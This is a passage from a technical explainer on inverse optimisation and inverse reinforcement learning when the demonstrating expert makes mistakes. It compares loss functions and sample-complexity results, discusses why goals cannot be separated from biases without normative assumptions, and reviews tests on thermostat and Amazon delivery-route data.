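A learner can reject a candidate objective after a single disagreement only if the expert is perfect. Otherwise, it has to compare candidates' observed error rates, which fluctuate by an amount of order 1/√T over T demonstrations. In the worst case, halving the error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations, rather than twice as many as with a perfect expert. If the best objective is rarely wrong, the fluctuations are smaller and the error again shrinks at a rate close to 1/T.

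The guarantee of Bertsimas and colleagues still holds when the data are imperfect, because it is only that a new choice will probably be within z of optimal under the learned objective, where z is the largest violation left in the sample. But a single mistake can determine z. Suppose a driver can save ten minutes on each of 100 trips by paying a toll, and the tolls are 5 cents, 15 cents and so on up to $9.95. The driver decides correctly on every trip except one, when they mistakenly pay $8.95.

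| What the learner minimises | Estimated value of a minute |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it insists on a perfect fit) | no value fits |
| The largest violation | 67.5 cents |
| The average violation | 45.5 to 46.5 cents |
| The number of wrong routes | 44.5 to 45.5 cents |

In the second row z is $2.20, so the guarantee holds but is nearly useless. The last two rows are close to the true 45 cents because 99 good choices outweigh one bad one.

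### What each loss measures

The average violation in the table is the *suboptimality loss*. For a candidate θ and an observed action â, it is

max over a of ⟨θ, ψ(s,a)⟩ − ⟨θ, ψ(s,â)⟩,

or how much better the expert could have done if θ were the objective. The *predictability loss* instead measures the distance from the observed action to the nearest action that is optimal under θ. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, prove that versions of both losses are zero exactly when the observed action is optimal. The choice between them therefore matters only when some demonstrations don't fit.

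Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, showed how much the choice of method can matter. In their simplest example, the expert chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise (θ + u)x, where u is random between −1 and 1 and the true θ is 1. The best decision is therefore always −1, but the learner sees it with normally distributed noise. After 1,000 observations, minimising the predictability loss gave an average error in θ of 0.0009. The average error was 0.48 for the method of Bertsimas and colleagues and 0.82 for an older method, hardly better than after 50 observations.

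The bias arises because these methods measure violations in units of the learned objective. An observation of −0.5 looks suboptimal by 0.5(θ + u), which the learner can reduce by lowering θ. An observation of −1.5 looks better than the best possible decision, but a method that counts only shortfalls ignores it, so it doesn't offset the downward bias in θ. If the method squares the shortfalls, the minimum is near θ = 0.52, which accounts for the error of 0.48. With the plain suboptimality loss, averaged without clipping, negative values would offset positive ones and the expected loss would be smallest at the true θ. This avoids the bias here, but in other problems the all-zero objective still has zero loss.

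Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising the predictability loss is NP-hard. Their exact method, which tries every point on a grid, is practical for at most four or five parameters. For larger problems, they first replace each observed decision with an average over similar contexts, then minimise the suboptimality of these smoothed decisions.

A more recent compromise is the *Fenchel–Young loss*, which Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, apply to noisy decisions. They subtract a small penalty from the score, such as λ/2 times the squared length of the decision, so that the best decision is unique and moves smoothly as θ changes. The suboptimality loss of this altered problem is convex when the score is linear in θ, and its gradient depends only on the difference between the altered problem's best decision and the observed one.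 Their guarantee covers the squared distance between the learner's decisions and the truly optimal ones. It is at most

2 × (squared distance between the altered and original best decisions) + (4/λ) × (excess loss),

averaged over contexts. A smaller λ reduces the first term and inflates the second. When the available decisions form a ball, the first term is of order λ², and the excess loss normally shrinks as 1/√T. The best compromise then makes the bound shrink only as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many demonstrations. The proof also assumes that, in each context, some allowed θ makes the altered problem's solution equal the average observed decision, which Li and colleagues concede could be a strong assumption.

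In one simulation with 1,000 noisy observations, the Fenchel–Young estimate had a parameter error of 0.38, against 2.59 to 4.96 for three older methods. In a second simulation, each coordinate of the decision could range from −1 to 1, so the best decision depended only on the signs of the weights. A method could therefore have zero regret without estimating the weights accurately. The Fenchel–Young method and the method of Bertsimas and colleagues both did so, with parameter errors of 2.19 and 5.50 respectively. The weights from the Bertsimas method were nearly zero but had the right signs.

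Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues avoid this collapse by relaxing the incenter. Their *augmented suboptimality loss* keeps the incenter's margin but penalises shortfalls instead of forbidding them, so the all-zero objective has a positive loss whenever the expert has more than one option.

Another approach guards against every distribution of data within some distance of the sample. It can also run into the empty-set problem. In an experiment with inconsistent measurements, *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) found that no distribution compatible with the model lay within a small distance of the data. Errors on new cases were typically lowest when the distance was just large enough to include a compatible distribution.

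An expert's decision can look suboptimal because the learner has the wrong constraints. For example, a driver who avoids the cheapest route may have a van too tall for a bridge on it. Kitaoka (2025), in *Inverse Mixed-Integer Programming*, learns constraints as well as objectives, for problems such as scheduling in which some decisions are whole numbers. The method first finds the tightest limits that permit every observed decision, then minimises the suboptimality loss within them. Kitaoka proves finite-sample guarantees, but only for decisions that were optimal under the true objective and constraints. The first step is especially fragile without that assumption. If a factory never schedules more than eight hours on a machine, and one record wrongly shows nine, the learned limit becomes nine hours and more data cannot lower it.

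### One answer or two

When an expert has several correct answers to choose from, Joshi and colleagues' learner deletes every reward that a demonstration contradicts, so a single bad demonstration can delete the true reward. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, ask what a learner can do when the demonstrator may be arbitrarily bad. The learner knows a finite list of N possible rewards, each with values between 0 and 1, and has to do nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true reward.

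When the expert is not perfectly optimal, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/ε² if the learner may give only one answer. If the learner may give two or more answers and only the best counts, the number grows as 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator is.

One example has a single context and two possible answers, a and b. Only one is correct, and the demonstrator gives it with probability 1/2 + 2ε. A learner that guesses at random is right half the time, so it falls short of the demonstrator by 2ε. To get within ε, it must work out which answer the demonstrator slightly favours. For ε = 0.01, that means determining whether the demonstrator chooses answer a 52 or 48 per cent of the time, which takes about 1,700 demonstrations for 95 per cent confidence. For ε = 0.001, it takes about 170,000. A learner allowed to give two answers needs no data, because it can give both and always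 include the correct one.

With one answer, the slow term is proportional to Δ, the amount by which the expert falls short of optimal. A nearly optimal expert therefore slows learning only slightly, and an optimal one doesn't slow it at all.

The learner for k answers keeps a weight on every reward and never deletes any. Like Joshi and colleagues' learner for k answers, it picks each answer to satisfy as much as possible of the weight that its earlier answers left unsatisfied, but it updates the weights differently. If rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the learner multiplies a reward's weight by 1 + k/4 if only the demonstrator's answer satisfies it, and by 3/4 if only the learner's answers do. Because of how the learner picks, the rewards that only its answers satisfy weigh at least k times as much as those that only the demonstrator's answer satisfies, so the total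 weight never rises above its starting value, N.

The true reward gains weight when the learner does worse than the demonstrator and loses weight when it does better. Since k is at least 2, each gain is at least as large, in logarithms, as each loss. (With k = 1 the factors would be 5/4 and 3/4, and the argument would fail.) The learner's losses minus its gains therefore never exceed

ln N / ln(1 + k/4).

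For 1,000 rewards and two answers, this is about 17, over any number of rounds and for any demonstrator. For random contexts, Chakraborty and Ma derive an explicit sample size. With ε and δ both at 5 per cent, 798 demonstrations are enough for two answers and 380 for ten. If one rule has to do nearly as well as the demonstrator under every reward on the list at once, the 1/ε rate still holds, but the benefit of having more than two answers can disappear.

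This helps a navigation app that can show two routes, though someone still has to pick the better one. The benchmark is also only the demonstrator's own performance, so a learner can meet it by being right half the time if the driver is. The learner never has to decide which reward is the true one.

### Separating goals from errors

An analyst who wants to improve on the expert has to decide which choices were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the analyst can't do this from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

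Suppose a driver pays tolls up to 45 cents per minute saved. The driver may value a minute at 45 cents and judge journey times correctly, or value it at 60 cents but underestimate every saving by a quarter. The driver would make the same choices from every menu in either case. But a bridge that saves ten million minutes a year would be worth $4.5 million a year in the first case and $6 million in the second.

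Potential shaping left a similar ambiguity, but observing the expert in other environments could remove it. Here that need not help, because the driver makes the same underestimate in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, so there is nothing further to observe. They also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever a learner does without resolving this ambiguity, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible regret.

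Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal what the person wants. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and planner together. Any such pair determines the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour, but some absurd pairs are hardly more complex. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Another has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that produces the behaviour regardless. A sensible account, which separates what the person wants from how the person goes wrong, contains more information and should be longer. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner also gives an account of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

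The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is short. Its conclusion is that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

As with potential shaping, the ambiguity is harmless to a learner who only has to imitate the driver, but it is a problem for one who wants to correct the driver's mistakes or estimate the value of the driver's time.

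Researchers choose a model of the expert's behaviour, such as perfect optimality or Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) observes that the standard models are wrong in most applications and looks for the exact conditions under which each one tolerates an error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even a very mild error in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

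A tiny rate of accidental choices can change the inferred reward more than an obvious change in habits, because in the formula of Cao and colleagues an action's reward includes λ times the logarithm of its probability. Suppose one expert takes a certain action once in a thousand times and another takes it once in a million. Their behaviour differs in about one choice in a thousand, but the inferred rewards for that action differ by about 6.9λ. If one expert took the action half the time and the other a quarter of the time, the inferred rewards would differ by only about 0.7λ.

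### What a model of the errors provides

Despite Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, a learner who specifies how errors arise can often recover the objective. Aswani and colleagues assume that each observation is the optimal decision plus noise that averages zero and doesn't depend on the context. They also assume that different parameters lead to different decisions in a non-negligible share of contexts, and that ties have probability zero. Under these and some technical conditions, minimising the predictability loss gives an estimate that converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows. The parameter-error rates for randomised experts in inverse reinforcement learning rest on the same kind of assumption about how errors arise.

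Zero-mean noise is a better model of measurement errors, such as a faulty thermometer's, than of mistaken choices. If a driver takes the wrong one of two roads 5 per cent of the time, the average choice lies 5 per cent of the way towards the wrong road. When the expert chooses from a list, it is more natural to model how often each action occurs.

Suppose the driver is less likely to pay as the toll rises, and the analyst assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely. The value of a minute is then the toll at which the driver pays half the time, and the analyst can estimate it to any accuracy given enough trips. The analyst can also sometimes tell from the record that the assumption is wrong. For example, if the driver takes the free road without thinking on one trip in five, the halfway toll is below the true value, but the driver will also refuse a one-cent toll a fifth of the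 time, which reveals the error.

The analyst has no such clue when a driver underestimates every saving by a quarter. At each toll, this driver pays exactly as often as one who judges times correctly and values a minute at 45 cents. An analyst who assumes unbiased errors will therefore report 45 cents, with more confidence as the data accumulate.

Evidence other than choices can help. The analyst could ask drivers how long their trips took, or show them exact times and see whether they pay more. It is still a normative assumption that the better-informed choice better reflects what a driver wants, though few people would object to it here.

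### Evidence from real experts

Some tests on real data contain no human choices. Li and colleagues use recorded travel times between 45 districts of downtown Los Angeles, but the "observed" decisions are shortest paths computed from those times. With two years of data, their method's routes had a relative regret of 0.84 per cent, compared with 3 to 30 per cent for four alternatives. This tests how well the methods handle changing travel times, not whether people take shortest paths.

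Aswani and colleagues did study people, using the settings of one thermostat in a university building in Berkeley. Their model has two unknowns: the occupants' preferred temperature relative to the temperature outside, and the weight they put on saving energy. After 1,000 training observations, the predictability loss gave a mean squared error of 1.31 on 14,500 other observations, compared with 2.21 and 2.22 for the two older methods. The typical error was therefore 1.1 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 1.5. With only ten training observations, the mean squared error was already 1.37, so nearly all of the remaining error was either noise or something the model can't express.

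The largest test uses routes driven by delivery drivers. In 2021 Amazon released 6,112 routes by experienced drivers in five American metropolitan areas as training data for a public competition. Entrants had to predict the order of stops on 3,072 further routes, and a lower score meant a closer match. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) later applied the augmented suboptimality loss to these data, without requiring any single set of costs to explain all the routes.

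Their general method learned a cost for travelling between each pair of delivery zones and scored 0.0535, which would have placed it 11th among the 48 finalists. A tailored version scored 0.0302, which would have placed it second. It used a modified algorithm and added penalties that the researchers devised after studying the routes and finding that drivers tended to finish one area before starting another and to move between zones with neighbouring code numbers.

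These scores are good evidence that inverse optimisation can predict what experienced people do in a complicated task, even when no objective fits perfectly. They are weaker evidence about what the drivers want, because the zone codes come from Amazon's planning system and the learned costs may partly describe how the company organises deliveries. The entry that won the competition predicted routes without learning an objective. For each new set of stops, it looked up similar past routes, extracted rules about which stops came together and in what order, and searched for a route that satisfied those rules.
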